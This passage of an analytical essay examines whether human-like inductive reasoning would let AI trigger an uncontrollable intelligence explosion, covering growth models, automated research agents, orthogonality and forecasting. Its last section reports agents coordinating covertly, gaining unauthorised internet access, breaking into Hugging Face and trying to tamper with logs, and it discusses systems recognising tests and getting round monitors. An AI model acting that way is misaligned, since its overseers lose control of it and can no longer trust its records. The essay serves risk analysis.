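For a case in between, economists often use a formula in which the speed-up is s^(1−h). If half of the work needs people (h = 0.5) and AI is 100 times as fast (s = 100), research goes 10 times as fast instead of twice as fast. The speed-up also has no upper limit, because more AI work always helps a little. But the feedback loop is weaker than with full automation, because each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−h). Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − h). This threshold is 1 with full automation, about 1.1 with h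 = 0.1, and 2 with h = 0.5, which is the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

Brute force requires tests that use little compute and give a clear score, and open-ended research often lacks such tests. If each test is a large training run, a system that uses brute force instead of judgement will soon run short of chips.

### Whether the human share can fall

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that anyone can specify. In his view, people will do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He points to software engineering, where many people expected a year ago that output would explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and they release software only moderately faster. Narayanan welcomes the bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to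 check what the AI is doing.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects AI to speed up research without runaway growth. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that friction in the process will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. But whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. The same progress is exponential if you measure the odds of beating a given player.

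More efficient software won't necessarily reduce h. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. A company could then have an enormous automated workforce that excels at optimising code but is still poor at choosing a research direction. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones. They also cite a "lack of taste" as a reason human labour might remain a bottleneck.

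However, the experience of software engineers reflects what models could do over the past year, and some weaknesses have disappeared in less time than that, so it doesn't show that h is fixed. In ARC-AGI-3, for instance, the leading models went from failing almost completely to exploring new games more efficiently than most people. AI can also shorten the human part without taking it over, by summarising results or listing possible explanations. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

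If h, the share of research work that people must still do, falls, most of the acceleration will come at the end. Suppose AI is 100 times as fast as people at whatever it can do, and h falls steadily from 0.5 to zero. Research goes 2.5 times as fast as it did without AI when h is 0.4, 3.3 times as fast at 0.3, 4.8 times at 0.2 and 9.2 times at 0.1. Automating the last tenth of the work then raises the speed to 100 times. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then a sudden jump, even if its AI systems were learning to do research at a steady rate. The jump will not happen if the last tenth consists of judgements that AI can neither make nor work around.

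## How much the argument depends on human-like induction

The induction premise is neither necessary nor sufficient for an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. Something has to do the induction that AI research requires, but it doesn't have to be an AI system that matches people on all four criteria. And a company could have such a system without an explosion following.

### Searching instead of judging

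A system with poor judgement can still make progress if it can test enough ideas. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) built to design algorithms, uses a language model to propose programs and an automatic evaluator to score them, then tries to improve the most promising ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system helped find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Google also uses it regularly to improve the design of its next AI chips.

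In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. Suppose the strong model gets 60% of questions right if it merely matches its weak teacher, and 80% if it learns from correct answers. A method that brings it to 70% has recovered half the gap.

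According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in only 112 hours, so the agents had the advantage of far more working time. But a company can afford many hours of agent work at $22 an hour.

The success may not have carried over to larger models. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the winning method improved a commercial version of Claude by only 0.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Judging whether a method that works in small models will work in a large one requires induction, because a score from the small models can't determine the answer.

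Search also depends on good proposals. A model that finds a working idea once in 1,000 tries needs a thousandth as many tests as one that finds one once in a million. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) let several language models make repeated attempts at mathematical problems and found large differences between them before anyone refined the search method. In *EvoX* (2026), a search with a fixed balance between exploring new ideas and refining old ones got stuck, while a system that revised its own search strategy kept making breakthroughs. Automatic scoring lowers the standard of induction that research requires, but a searcher still has to choose what to try and notice when a strategy is failing.

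### Leaving the hypotheses to people

People could supply the inductive reasoning while AI does everything else. OpenAI already works partly like this. Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning is a minimal share of the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. Even when agents succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once.

The human share of the work limits how fast research can move, but the limit may be high. If people keep a tenth of the work, research can still move up to ten times as fast, enough to fit three years of progress into less than four months. That would count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, even if people still supplied every hypothesis.

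It would also give people less control than it seems to, because someone who picks a hypothesis from a list of three has much less influence than whoever wrote the list. People would make ten times as many decisions a month, based on results that AI systems had prepared, and would no longer gain experience from running experiments themselves.

### Reasoning that works but isn't human-like

An AI system might also do research well even if it falls well short of people on some criteria. It might need 100 experiments where a good scientist needs five, but run all 100 overnight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to have uneven abilities of this kind. They call an intelligence "strange" if it combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make.

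Chilson and Schwitzgebel give image recognition as an example. Someone can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network that labeled the original correctly gets the altered one wrong. They cite a 2019 study which found that the networks were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, whereas critics had taken such mistakes as proof that the networks had learned nothing real. A network with an unfamiliar prior can therefore find real patterns that people miss and also fail where no person would.

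Strange reasoning is easiest to use when someone can check the result. AlphaEvolve produced a circuit that Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive, and Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can test whether a circuit works without understanding the reasoning behind it. A strange judgement about which research programme to fund for two years is much harder to check, so a company would have to trust it or ignore it.

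### Without a single scale of intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the idea that intelligence has a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and argue that there is no neutral way to weigh one goal or environment against another. Suppose one system scores 90 for programming and 40 for research judgement, and another scores 60 for both. With equal weights, the first leads 65 to 60. If judgement counts for three quarters of the total, the second leads 60 to 52.5.

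This is a problem for versions of the argument in which intelligence itself explodes, because they require a scale on which intelligence can rise. Bales and colleagues add that even a ranking would not be enough for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If we know only the order in which runners finished, we can't tell whether the winner was 10% faster than the runner-up. Likewise, if we can only rank intelligences, it makes no sense to say that a 10% gain in intelligence produces a 10% gain in the ability to design AI.

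The argument still holds if it concerns a narrower ability that amplifies itself, as in Chalmers's version, which does not rely on "intelligence". Bales and colleagues' example is skill at designing and training neural networks. Part of this skill can be measured on a proper scale, since it makes sense to say that a company needs half as many chips for the same work. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how to combine such savings with gains that let a system do something new.

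The narrower version supports a weaker conclusion, though, because an explosion in skill at AI research doesn't imply one in skill at biology or persuasion. Those abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in a strange intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two work differently. If one of those advantages is essential to research, it will slow the research down.

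Some of the evidence that critics cite against the argument is also weak. Claude's failures on riddles with the trick removed don't show that it can't do research, just as optical illusions don't show that people can't. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would likewise be poor evidence that a system can do everything a person who solved those games could do. But failures at research itself still count. The agents in the shadow evaluations drew sweeping conclusions from experiments that were too small, which is a weakness in the ability the argument depends on.

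### From the ability to a loss of control

Even if the induction premise is true, companies must still choose to use the ability for AI research. Anthropic, for example, deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in that field. The systems might also be reluctant to improve themselves. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that an AI system may see self-improvement as a risk because it can't be sure its successors will share its goals. A system with good inductive reasoning would be more likely to notice that risk.

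The research must then produce accelerating growth, which depends on returns to research and on bottlenecks such as chips. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of the three, however, the plausible range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The outcomes depend on both the premise and these growth conditions:

| | Growth conditions met | Growth conditions not met |
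|---|---|---|
| **Premise true** | An explosion, if companies use the systems for research | A one-off speed-up, and perhaps millions of expert-level AI workers |
| **Premise false** | Rapid progress wherever search or human judgement can fill the gap | Progress at a pace set mostly by people and chips |

None of these outcomes determines whether people lose control. An explosion could produce systems that do what people want. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that even without an explosion, millions of human-level systems could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. If the premise is false but growth is fast, the resulting systems could be very good at hacking but poor at judging consequences.

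Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals are not. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

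The induction premise mainly affects the first protection. If we became certain that no technical barrier would hold, the risk in this example would double to 12.5%. If the chance of that barrier failing were only 5%, the risk would fall to about 0.6%. Evidence against the premise could therefore be very reassuring, but only if search, human judgement and strange reasoning could not replace the missing ability. No evidence for the premise could establish that a catastrophe will happen, because such evidence does little to settle whether the other protections will fail.

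### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon claim that the standard argument for AI risk changes its meaning midway. They set it out like this:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

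Step 2 is known as the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think it is true of *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. But they think step 1 needs *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. A chess program finds excellent moves by considering only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that electricity and human opponents affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can realise this would not also ask whether winning at chess matters more than human lives.

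In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both steps. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its present goal. It could understand human ethics and still have no reason to act on it.

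Häggström allows that there might be moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and be moved to act on. He doubts this, but thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Bales and colleagues reply more simply that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened huge numbers of others without ever rethinking their goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis on different grounds. Intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, so what they learn depends on what they need, and the paper concludes that intelligence can't be separated from values. But rats also have values, and those values don't stop them from eating farmers' grain. Even if every intelligent system has values of some kind, people could still find those values disastrous.

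### Two senses of "inductive reasoning"

The argument for an intelligence explosion could make the same mistake with "inductive reasoning":

1. AI systems have, or soon will have, flexible inductive reasoning.
2. Systems with flexible inductive reasoning can do AI research as well as people.
3. So AI systems can, or soon will be able to, do AI research as well as people.

If the term means what puzzle benchmarks measure, there is good evidence for step 1, but step 2 is doubtful because researchers often have to decide for themselves what to observe and what counts as success, which a benchmark's designer decides for the player. If the term covers everything research requires, step 2 is close to true by definition, but nobody has shown that step 1 is true. Anyone who supports step 1 with benchmark scores and then relies on the research meaning in step 2 is using the term in two different senses.

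Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved like foot soldiers. They ran hundreds of experiments but never went back to ask whether their approach to the question was wrong.

The best reply is to use the research meaning throughout and treat benchmark scores as evidence for step 1. The argument is then valid, and the dispute is about how well the scores predict research ability. There is some reason to think they predict it well. Models eventually mastered both ARC-AGI-1, where solvers were told what to do with each puzzle, and ARC-AGI-3, where they also had to discover the goal. Stepping back from a problem also helps in reaching goals, so training that rewards results could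 teach models to do it.

That reply also has a weakness. We know from studying people that those who are good at unfamiliar puzzles often have other abilities that help in research, but we can't assume that the same abilities go together in a strange intelligence. The only way to find out is to measure puzzle scores and research results for the same AI systems and see whether they rise together.

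### Whether "soon" is justified

The claim that AI systems will *soon* have an ability is itself an inductive conclusion. Chan and colleagues base their tentative forecast on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

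The choice of trend makes a large difference. Suppose AI systems could complete eight-hour tasks in September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published their paper. If task length doubled every three months, it would double seven times in the 21 months to June 2028 and reach 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would double three times and reach 64 hours, or eight working days.

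Past measurements fit "every three months" and "every three months until the end of 2026, then every seven" equally well. This is Goodman's problem with green and grue emeralds again. The second rule looks artificial, but it would be the better one if progress were about to slow. A forecaster therefore needs to know what has been driving the trend and whether those causes will last. AI systems increasingly help with the research, which could keep progress fast, but Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

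Forecasts of the explosion itself are less secure, because they go further beyond the data. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested the underlying growth models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the growth an intelligence explosion would involve.

Predictions that AI would soon reach a limit have often failed too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s and 1970s that computers could not match human intelligence, but Bales and colleagues note that machine learning has moved beyond many of the methods he criticised. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention two more recent doubts, about whether larger language models would ever learn to plan and whether models could learn from data made by other models. Since then, much of the progress in mathematics and programming has come from models that learn from their own attempts, with a computer checking the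 answers. Gary Marcus, who raised the doubt about planning, could fairly reply that this progress required new training methods as well as larger models.

These failures are a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, but they don't show that AI has no limits. Critics usually become known for pointing out limits that someone can test, and developers can train models to overcome those. A limit that is hard to measure, such as poor judgement about which questions matter, may last longer and attract less attention.

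Expectations inside the industry have also changed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that human-level AI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations within a decade. That target explains why companies are spending so much on the attempt, but it isn't evidence that anyone will reach it.

### What "uncontrollable" means

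"Uncontrollable" can describe quite different situations. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people free in their personal lives, from a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They count only the second, along with extinction and near-extinction, as an existential catastrophe. An explosion could also remain under human control, but only that of a few people. Chan and colleagues worry that a government or company with vastly better AI could escape the checks that others place on it.

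Speed makes control harder because many safeguards take a fixed amount of time. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-month safety review will span what would now be two and a half years of progress. AI can speed up some safeguards, but not all. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic has warned that self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

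Companies are also tempted to reduce oversight, since every human check slows the work. An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can get around restrictions even without an intelligence explosion. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

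Poor generalisation can make such systems dangerous. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that learned to collect apples in a game while monsters attacked it. It also learned to collect shields for protection, and it kept collecting them in places with no monsters. Its training had rewarded a habit that was useful only in the original setting. In a game this wastes a few moves, but a system that managed a power grid could do serious damage by following an old habit in new conditions.

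Good generalisation carries different risks. A system that can work out the hidden rules of a game from a few moves may also be able to work out when people are testing it, what their monitoring software detects, and how to get round a new restriction. The same ability should make accidents less likely by helping it infer what people want from a few examples. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue another goal, as Häggström's paperclip system does when it keeps making paperclips.

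The most worrying system would be one whose abilities carry over to new situations but whose good behaviour does not. Inductive skill and good behaviour need separate tests, and a test of behaviour becomes less reliable as the system gets better at recognising tests.
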